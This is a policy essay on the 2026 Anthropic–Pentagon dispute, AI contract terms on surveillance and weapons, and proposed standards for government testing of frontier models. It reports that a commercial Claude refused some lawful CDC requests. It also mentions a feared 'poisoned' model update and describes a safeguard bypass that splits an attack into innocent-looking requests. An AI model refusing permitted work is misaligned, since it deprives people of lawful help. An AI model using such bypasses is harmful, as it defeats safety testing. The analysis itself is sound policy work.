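The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to the Department's GenAI.mil platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

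Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended each ban on different grounds in emails to the Department. He thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he wrote that AI made things possible that lawmakers had not foreseen, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A more reliable model could remove the objection to weapons, but much of the objection to surveillance would remain because it concerns gaps in the law.

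At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Department's many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

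Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. This would have barred a Navy supplier from buying access to Claude even for work unrelated to the military. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban, but Hegseth had not withdrawn it by late August.

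The formal letter that arrived on March 4 was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter applied only to Claude used directly in Department contracts and left the vast majority of customers unaffected. In court, however, Anthropic said the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars. Both statements can be true, because customers were reacting to Hegseth's post as well as the letter. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them.

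### Why the Department called Anthropic a supply-chain risk

The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. It is dated March 2, one working day after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael argued that Anthropic's terms amounted to an "operational veto" and that the company had become hostile through the press. He also warned that it could disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

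The government soon stopped relying on that warning. Anthropic supplies a fixed copy of the model, and showed that it cannot later change the copy, shut it down or see the Department's queries. Government lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update, a new version with harmful behaviour hidden in it.

A more serious worry is that a lab's training largely determines what a model refuses to do, and testers can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic's choices had got in the way of lawful public work, though nothing in the court record suggests malice and the company worked with the government to fix the problem.

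But the same worry applies to every AI supplier. The Department tests each new Claude model and decides when to install it. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only remaining difference between Anthropic and its rivals was trust.

Michael gave two reasons for distrusting Anthropic. He said that at a December meeting its leaders had expected the Department to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, although Amodei had since told the Department that the company had no objection. A buyer might reasonably find such a supplier difficult, but neither is good evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own product.

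### The two lawsuits

The Department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Lin suspended the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 on March 26, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban. On August 27, she ruled against the government on nearly every claim, finding that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public and had given it no chance to respond first.

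Lin also held that the statute did not fit the facts, because it covers covert sabotage by an adversary and Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. Hegseth had asserted that no milder measure would work, but the record contained no discussion of any. Under the Department's rules, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, not from Michael. Lin left the Department free to choose another supplier, a right Anthropic had never disputed.

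The federal appeals court in Washington reviewed the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and was more deferential from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

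In September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent it from doing authorised work, as Huamani reported. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the Department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

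Both rulings can stand because they interpret different statutes, but the judges took very different views of similar evidence. Lin looked for a specific reason to suspect Anthropic of sabotage and found none. Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao seemed to require less. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that they suggested at the hearing that AI's unpredictability and the Department's distrust of the supplier might be enough.

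If distrust is enough to justify the Pentagon's label, a supplier takes a large risk whenever it bargains hard. Anthropic made a similar argument on October 13, when it asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. The majority's reasoning also has some merit, because judges know less than the Department about which risks a military system can tolerate.

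In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full D.C. Circuit would probably rehear Anthropic's case. The court had not yet decided whether to do so. He based his prediction on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

Because the court never suspended this designation, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in military work. In early March, the Department set a 180-day limit for the removal, but it was evidently still unfinished in late September. Lin's ruling does, however, block Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic and stop agencies from carrying out Trump's order.

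### Agencies that wanted Mythos anyway

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, the day before the appeals court left the designation in force. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed opportunities to collaborate on the model. The NSA had begun deploying it, according to news reports from around that time cited in Lin's August order. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had told its offices in March to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. Civilian agencies also wanted Mythos, but in June many were still waiting for White House guidance.

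An official could defend this. The NSA might have looked for software flaws by running Mythos on an isolated network, where a sabotaged model would do less harm than in a weapons system. A careful buyer can also accept a risk to gain an ability it cannot get elsewhere.

That defence doesn't fit what officials said and did in the first week of March. Michael had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Hegseth had also wanted Anthropic to keep serving the Department for up to six months. Lin concluded that this conduct was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

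The most likely explanation is that the government had no single view of Anthropic. Some officials wanted the model's abilities, others wanted to make an example of the company, and nobody required them to agree before acting. A lab therefore cannot assume that being useful to one agency will protect it from another. The inconsistency helped Anthropic in the California case but was not enough to win the Washington case.

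### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its contract with the Pentagon on February 27, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. The contract language that drew337494 quotes in *Perfectly Transparent* allowed the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI said the agreement also reflected its principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. In the post, drew337494 objected that the wording did not quite prohibit anything.

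The Decoder reported that some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal and some ChatGPT users switched to Claude. On March 2 the company announced extra terms. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the added language rules out domestic surveillance of US persons, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Axios reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on the surveillance language but not formally signed it.

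According to TechRadar, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the original terms had left open "novel ways that AI could potentially enable legal surveillance". Amodei had given much the same reason for Anthropic's ban. OpenAI's amended position on surveillance was therefore closer to Anthropic's than the government's treatment of the two companies suggests. OpenAI also told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

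To enforce its limits, OpenAI relies on the contract, its technical safeguards, the involvement of its own staff, existing law, and a requirement that the models run only in the cloud. The cloud requirement matters most for weapons, because a drone cannot use a model in a data centre once it has lost its radio link, though it might while still connected.

These arrangements probably give OpenAI more practical control over a model in military use than Anthropic had. Anthropic had only contractual bans and no technical means of enforcing them. If the Department mainly feared that a supplier could interfere with a running system, it should have worried more about OpenAI's terms. The Department could reply that OpenAI had accepted the principle of lawful use and so had less reason to interfere, but that reply again depends on trust rather than on the technology.

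### Why a promise to obey the law differs from a named prohibition

A lab that accepts any lawful use still prohibits illegal surveillance. The difference appears when surveillance is legal, or when the agency's lawyers say it is. Suppose a defence agency wants to know where a million Americans went last month (an invented example):

1. The agency buys phone-location records from a data broker. Its lawyers conclude that it needs no warrant, because the broker sells the records to anyone who pays.
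2. It asks a model to match the records with names, addresses and social media posts, and to write a profile of each person. If an analyst needed two hours per profile, the job would take 1,000 analysts about a year. A thousand copies of a model, each taking 30 seconds per profile, would finish in under nine hours.
3. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the agency has to ask only whether the law forbids the project. Its lawyers have already said no, so it goes ahead.
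4. Under a ban on mass surveillance of Americans, the agency would break the contract even if every step was legal.
5. A year later, Congress or the courts might change what is legal. What the agency may do under the "any lawful use" clause changes automatically, in either direction. The named ban stays the same until both parties amend it.

The second step is why Amodei and Brown worried about surveillance that is legal. Lawmakers had less need to forbid this kind of project when it would have taken a thousand people a year to complete.

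A named ban also has weaknesses. The parties have to agree on what "mass" means, such as whether it covers profiles of 500 people at a protest. The lab also has to find out about a violation before it can object. Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude, so its ban depended on officials' honesty and on insiders reporting violations.

OpenAI's amended clause combines the two approaches. It names domestic surveillance, and the added language on purchased data seems to cover the broker's records in the example. But it prohibits only intentional use, and it begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it prohibits nothing those laws allow. OpenAI could answer that the language on purchased data would then serve no purpose where the law already allows such purchases. OpenAI's answer seems better, but adding "whether or not the law permits it"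 to the clause would have avoided the dispute.

### The four labs' terms compared

Much less is known about Google's and xAI's terms. Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violates international norms, but the company removed those passages in February 2025. The removal allowed for more military work, but it does not show what Google's contracts now allow. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) cites a Department announcement of agreements with leading AI companies to run their models on classified networks.

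Hegseth's January policy applies to every AI supplier, so any lab that has signed a contract since then has probably accepted the "any lawful use" wording, though it could have negotiated additions, as OpenAI did. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the government, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

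| Lab | Permitted uses | Stated prohibitions | Who enforces them | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the designation | National security work, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare | Contract and usage policy only | Detailed descriptions in court papers |
| OpenAI, with the March 2026 additions | All lawful purposes | Intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data; use by the NSA and similar agencies without a new agreement. OpenAI says the deal also rules out powering autonomous weapons | Contract, technical safeguards, cloud-only operation and OpenAI staff | The clauses OpenAI has published |
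| Google | Probably any lawful use, under the Department's policy | Unknown | Unknown | The change to its AI principles, but not its contract terms |
| xAI | Probably any lawful use, under the Department's policy | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The public can check the wording of the terms for two of the labs. Outsiders cannot see what a model does on a classified network, so they cannot check compliance with any lab's terms, and a breach might stay secret for years. Anthropic's terms are the best documented only because the company went to court over them.

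### Who should decide

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats the policy on autonomous weapons as a question for governments and democracies, not vendors, because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace a lab's chief executive. Leaving the question to vendors also has a practical drawback, since a military with ten AI suppliers, each with its own list of forbidden uses, would have to check every task against ten lists.

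Waiting for a supplier's permission could also be dangerous. If Michael described the December meeting accurately, an officer who needed an exception would have had to call Anthropic during an operation. The Department was right to reject such a procedure. But the only evidence for the procedure is Michael's declaration, and Amodei publicly accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

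A supplier knows things about its product that the customer does not. An engine maker that refuses to certify an engine above a certain altitude is making a judgement about the engine, not interfering in foreign policy, even if the air force wants to fly higher. Anthropic's refusal over autonomous weapons was mostly a judgement of this kind about its own product.

Anthropic's refusal over surveillance is harder to defend on those grounds, because the company was partly trying to fill what it saw as a gap in the law. Critics can fairly say that filling such gaps is Congress's job. Still, a company does not have to sell its product for every legal purpose, and the Department had other suppliers. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to one.

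The government can decide what its forces do while the supplier decides what it sells, as long as each side is free to end the deal. The Department could have ended its contracts with Anthropic and bought from OpenAI, which Lin's ruling would have allowed. Instead, it used a power meant for saboteurs against a company that had refused openly. Its lawyers said it feared that Claude would still reach its systems through subcontractors, but Michael's memorandum did not mention this.

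If the Department could not manage without Claude, the Defense Production Act would have matched its argument better. Officials would have had to say that the country needed the model and defend forcing a company to supply it for uses the company considered unsafe. Anthropic would probably have challenged that in court too, but the case would have been about who decides how the military uses AI rather than whether Anthropic was a saboteur.

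A lab negotiating such terms now can avoid one of Anthropic's problems by defining each banned use precisely enough for an officer to apply it without calling for clarification. It should also consider when to speak publicly. Lin found that private negotiations had stayed respectful and that nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. She held that the Constitution protects such public criticism, but Anthropic waited more than five months for her final ruling and is still excluded from Pentagon work.

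## What a common standard for access would have to contain

In February, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on its own, and OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems within hours. People at both companies worried about legal surveillance of Americans, so both might have got better terms if neither had been willing to sign first. The same problem comes up whenever a government negotiates with labs one at a time over who may test or use a model. A common standard would settle some of those terms in advance and make them public.

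### Why labs bargain separately

Suppose a government makes the same unwelcome demand, such as an exclusive testing period, of two competing labs. Each accepts or refuses without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are illustrative, and a higher number is better for the lab.

| | Lab B refuses | Lab B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A refuses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
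| Lab A accepts | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Lab A does better by accepting the government's demand, whether or not Lab B accepts. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if B refuses, and 1 instead of 0 if B accepts. Lab B faces the same choice, so both accept and get 1 each. They would each get 3 if both refused, assuming the government needs at least one of them and would soften its demand.

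Labs negotiate with Washington repeatedly, which gives them some reason to refuse its demands. Suppose each lab refuses for as long as the other does, and both accept every demand after the first acceptance. If a lab gives each negotiation δ times the weight of the one before, always refusing is worth 3/(1 − δ), while accepting now is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Refusing is at least as good if δ is at least 1/3. But if a lab can hide its acceptance for one extra round, it gets 4 twice before its rival responds, and δ must be at least about 0.58. Secret deals therefore make it harder for labs to keep refusing together, even if they give future negotiations considerable weight.

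The table counts only the labs' interests, so two labs that jointly refused a sensible request for safety testing would get 3 each even though everybody else became less safe. It may also understate how much a lab loses by refusing alone. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI "took note" of how the government had treated Anthropic before signing its own Pentagon contract. That is an inference about OpenAI's motives, but any lab would have noticed that treatment.

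Officials also have reasons to prefer private agreements, because foreign intelligence services can learn from a published rule what the agencies are looking for, and the rule limits what officials can ask of the next lab. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He does not name the models, and found it unclear why officials keep this secret.

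They may also have had no rule to publish. In late June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the administration did not know what requirements a model as strong as Mythos would have to meet before a broad release. Officials finished the federal framework five weeks later, so they may know now.

Antitrust law limits what labs can do about this together. In 1990, in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association*, the US Supreme Court ruled against lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the District of Columbia raised their fees, even though the lawyers had a political aim. Labs that jointly refused over surveillance would have a better argument, because they would not be asking for more money, but they would still be competitors agreeing not to sell to a customer. An agreement to delay new models could also look like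 a restriction on output. American law generally protects joint lobbying, so labs can safely ask for a common rule together, but enforcing one through a joint refusal would be legally risky.

### What existing documents say about access

| Document | Whom it binds | Who gets access | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Companies that signed, voluntarily | Nobody has a right to it | Criticism |
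| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | The European Commission and experts it appoints | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Companies that signed, voluntarily | The EU AI Office gets reports, and independent evaluators get models | The Commission can enforce the AI Act itself |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies | Members get information from each other | No published penalty |
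| Severity scale for jailbreaks, promised in June 2026 | Anthropic, which promised to help develop it | Nobody | Commerce could say that Anthropic had broken its undertakings |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | Outside evaluators, on unspecified terms | No announced enforcement mechanism |

The Seoul commitments are weaker for allied testers than their international setting suggests. Signatories agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by their "home governments", meaning the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters, and by other bodies those governments consider suitable. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the home government is the United States. If a British official cited the Seoul text against the US-first request, the same text would give the US government a say in which other testers count.

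The EU AI Act is the only document in the table that lets a public authority demand access to a model and fine a lab for withholding it. The Commission can ask for access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, when a provider's documents are not enough or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline. For a lab with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

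The duties on new general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could use these powers to enforce them only from August 2, 2026. Models already on sale before the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission therefore could not yet have fined Anthropic in April 2026, when the company gave Mythos Preview to AISI and to no other government tester outside the United States. The Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market, so a model offered only to American organisations, as Mythos 5.1 was at launch, probably falls outside it. An approved-partner list can therefore keep a model away from European regulators as well as European customers.

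The EU's Code of Practice gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among those that had signed by August 2025. Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which requires signatories to report to the AI Office on a high-risk model at about the time of its release and to arrange outside evaluation, with some exceptions. The AI Office does not get a testing period before launch.

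Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum would be a natural place to develop the severity scale that Anthropic promised to work on with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, since all four are members.

A severity scale for jailbreaks could restrain decisions to withdraw access, though it would not grant access to anyone. Software engineers already score ordinary security flaws from 0 to 10. A comparable jailbreak scale might measure how many kinds of request a technique unlocks, how much skill it needs, and how much the answers add to what weaker models provide. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's June jailbreak would have scored close to zero on the last measure. However, a scale based only on the model's answers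 would not reflect how quickly outsiders had got past part of the safeguards. The companies drafting the scale also have an interest in low scores, so government testers should help write it.

### The appeal to the United Nations

On September 23, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for common rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted international standards, quick incident reports, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked governments to "establish common standards" for testing and to find ways to verify what models can do, according to *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

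Neither request, as reported, covered who may test a model. Two governments can adopt the same test even if only one of them has access to the model. Amodei spoke three weeks after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to Britain's testers. The day before the meeting, Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the United States to lead work on technical standards.

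The US government refused the broader idea. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios opposed constraining the technology with a "new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technology cliques that force other countries to take sides. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said his government would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. Giving early access to American and British testers but not Chinese ones would create the kind of clique Fu described. Washington and the labs are unlikely to give Chinese agencies early access to models, so a standard for access will probably begin among allies.

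Six days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that sets out four levels of checks on their models, with roles for outside evaluators and independent members of each company's board (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Neither article describes a right for any government to test the models. Amazon and Microsoft, which sell access to other labs' models, did not sign.

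Officials can still cite the accord. On December 5, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it was critical that labs act responsibly "as they committed" in the accord. A company that a lab leaves off a partner list could hardly cite the accord in the same way, because no published term covers partner lists.

### Two bills in Congress

House members introduced two bills on July 23 that would give the government explicit power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act has the more careful procedure. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it based on a fresh finding. Each order would state its basis and what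 the developer must do to have it lifted. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

That is a great improvement on the letter Anthropic received in June, which gave no specific reasons. The bill would also require notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. Commerce might not have been able to restrict Fable 5 under the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Where the risk is help with cyber weapons, that help must also be "not otherwise publicly available", and Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce what Amazon had reported.

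The bill leaves officials a way around this procedure. The procedure would be the only way to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but Commerce based its June letter partly on the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. Commerce could give that reason again in another export-control letter. A common standard would have to cover every restriction on access, whatever legal power the government uses.

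The FRONTIER Act also doesn't set an order in which governments test models. It gives access to private auditors and to licensed verification organisations, which would continuously assess the largest developers, defined as companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and Commerce could raise that threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a model could become very good at hacking and stay below the threshold. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill lets developers decide whether to release a risky model and would permanently override state laws.

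The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security slow or shut down a model (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The secretary could use this power after an incident such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage (TechRepublic, *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*). A developer that defied an order could face a penalty of $20 million a day (Tom's Hardware, *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*). Amazon's report described a weakness but no such harm, so this bill would probably not have covered the June shutdown either.

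Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) contains one term that customers need: a developer would tell users about an order, and how it might affect them, "to the extent practicable". In its contract, Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to notify customers of a suspension but has no duty to explain the suspension's effects.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that by mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

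### The joint statement on cryptography

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly responded to a government concern. VandeHei reports that both companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. He writes that the administration asked labs to pause the work and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA has disputed reports of such a request (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

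On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect the new standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies did not consider them an immediate threat. They restricted access to the findings and kept their methods private, but did not announce a pause in the research. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

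If the government did ask for a pause and either company declined, that would be the first known refusal by a lab since the June shutdown, but the statement does not settle whether this happened. It put both companies' position on record in the same words, which would make it harder for an official to tell one of them that the other had privately accepted more. It was hardly an act of defiance, though. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the companies and the administration coordinated their statements that day, after a week of confusing warnings.

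The US government was the only one the companies mentioned telling about the weaknesses, though they may have told others. German banks and British hospitals also rely on encryption, and their governments would want to know when they would be told. A standard for access should cover dangerous findings as well as models.

### A minimum set of terms

None of these documents covers the whole problem, but several contain parts worth copying. The following seven terms would be enough to start with. The numbers of days are proposals that negotiators could change without changing the structure.

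1. The government publishes which abilities bring a model under review, and each lab publishes what it requires of approved partners. The test questions themselves can stay secret.
2. Government testers that meet published containment rules all receive the model within three days of one another. Each gets 21 days with a nearly final version, including a copy with reduced safeguards. If the lab corrects the model, the testers get at most seven more days, once.
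3. Recipients in the same position get the same access. A difference needs a reason, such as poor security or a legal bar, that the lab or government applies to everyone.
4. Whoever refuses, delays or withdraws access gives written reasons within five working days, and states whether the decision came from the lab, a government request or a legal order.
5. Labs give 30 days' notice of ordinary changes. In an emergency they give notice the same day and identify the models and users affected. A government's emergency restriction lapses after 14 days unless officials renew it with a new written finding.
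6. The affected party can appeal to someone who did not make the decision. That person rules within ten working days, or five if a model is already offline, and whoever imposed the restriction has to justify it.
7. Within a week of release, the lab records in a public register which governments tested the model, when, and with what depth of access, and who asked for any limits. It may delay an entry for 90 days on security grounds, but an overseer with a security clearance sees it immediately.

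Together, these terms address the four faults: promises that a lab cannot keep at the same time, unexplained differences, unannounced changes, and conduct that doesn't match public statements.

The June shutdown shows why the emergency limits should be short. It lasted 18 days, so the FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit would never have applied. For an appeal filed on Friday, June 12, a deadline of ten business days would have required a decision by June 29, allowing for the Juneteenth holiday. That was one day before Commerce lifted the controls. A deadline of five business days would have required a decision by June 22.

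Labs could adopt much of this without waiting for Congress. Any lab can publish its criteria, give reasons and keep its own register. Labs that adopt the terms independently avoid most of the antitrust risk of a joint refusal. However, an appeal against a government order needs a statute, and the testing order needs Washington to give up long exclusive periods. In return, Britain could accept strict containment rules for AISI, whose agents acted against real targets in July. The same rules should apply to American testers.

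### The terms applied to a model that can hack

In a hypothetical case, a lab has a model that can break into ordinary company networks without help. The lab sends a nearly final version to the US testers on day 0, and AISI has it by day 3. Testing ends on day 24. If the US agencies instead had exclusive access for 30 days and AISI followed with 21, testing would end on day 51.

On day 10, AISI finds that the safeguards fail when a user splits an attack into small, innocent-looking requests. It tells the lab and the US testers that day. The lab sends everyone a corrected version on day 16, and testing now has to finish by day 31. If the testers had worked one after another, AISI would not have received the model until day 30, and the lab might have discovered the problem only after its American partners had begun using the model.

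The lab then chooses its first partners. Two banks with equally good security apply, one in Ohio and one in Frankfurt, and a US official asks the lab to leave out the Frankfurt bank. Under the third term, the bank's being German is not enough reason to exclude it. If American intelligence suggests that intruders are inside its network, that is a fair reason. An American bank with the same problem should have to wait too. The lab can tell the Frankfurt bank that the US government asked for the delay on security grounds, and the reviewer can examine the intelligence in private. The bank should at least learn that it needs to check its network.

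Two days after the general release, a competitor finds a way around the safeguards and reports it to the lab and the government. Officials want the model taken offline. They can order this immediately if they write down what the jailbreak allows and why a narrower restriction, such as blocking hacking requests, would not work. The reviewer can compare these reasons with the severity scale. The order ends after two weeks unless officials justify renewing it.

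The terms would not settle a disagreement between governments. If AISI considered the model safe enough and the NSA did not, Washington could still stop the release under its own law. But the terms would give Britain its own results and a dated record of the American decision.

### Objections to a common standard

Secrecy is sometimes necessary, as with the cryptography findings. Describing the mathematics before everyone has changed their encryption could help an attacker, and even a timeline of the discoveries might offer clues. But officials can keep such findings secret without hiding how long a review takes or how to appeal. Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) suggests a workable compromise for safety reports. A developer could redact a public report for national-security reasons, but would have to describe and justify the redaction and give the government a full copy. A lab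 that released a model under security-related confidentiality obligations could delay publishing its report until a wider release.

An adversary could infer from a register entry marked "withheld" that testers had found something. The seventh term therefore lets a lab delay the whole entry, even though the public would then know nothing for up to 90 days. The delay is acceptable only if the overseer is independent, so an official in the office that asked for the secrecy would be a poor choice.

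The complaint that fixed rules are too slow is stronger. The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce 180 days to write its main rules. In about the same length of time in 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House report on AI. Technical thresholds written into law would probably become obsolete too.

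The standard should fix the procedure and let testers update the thresholds, because a rule that a government must give reasons does not become outdated when models improve. Deciding access by discretion has not been especially fast either, since federal agencies waited for guidance on Mythos.

A standard could also entrench large firms, which can afford lawyers and staff to deal with testers. The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid this by placing its heaviest duties on the companies that spend the most. Rep. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said it focuses on only "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That approach works for audits but less well for testing, because a small company's model could be as good at hacking as a large company's. The government should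 instead pay for the tests and give small developers a secure place to run them. Small firms also stand to gain from a standard, since the present system favours companies that officials invite to briefings.

Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, warns that any compulsory review before release gives officials leverage to demand unrelated concessions. Loesel's example is China, where regulators began by registering algorithms in 2022 and ended up withholding approval from AI services over ideology. Loesel would rather have labs voluntarily share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release.

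Loesel wrote this in May, before the Commerce Department took Anthropic's two models off the market. Both Anthropic and OpenAI already had voluntary testing agreements with CAISI, and the government still pressured them in other ways. Loesel describes a real danger, but leaving the process informal has not removed it. A standard should instead limit reviews to the published abilities and let a lab go ahead when the testing period ends unless officials issue an order the lab can appeal. An official who wanted a model to express different political views would then have to make that demand in writing and defend it to a reviewer.
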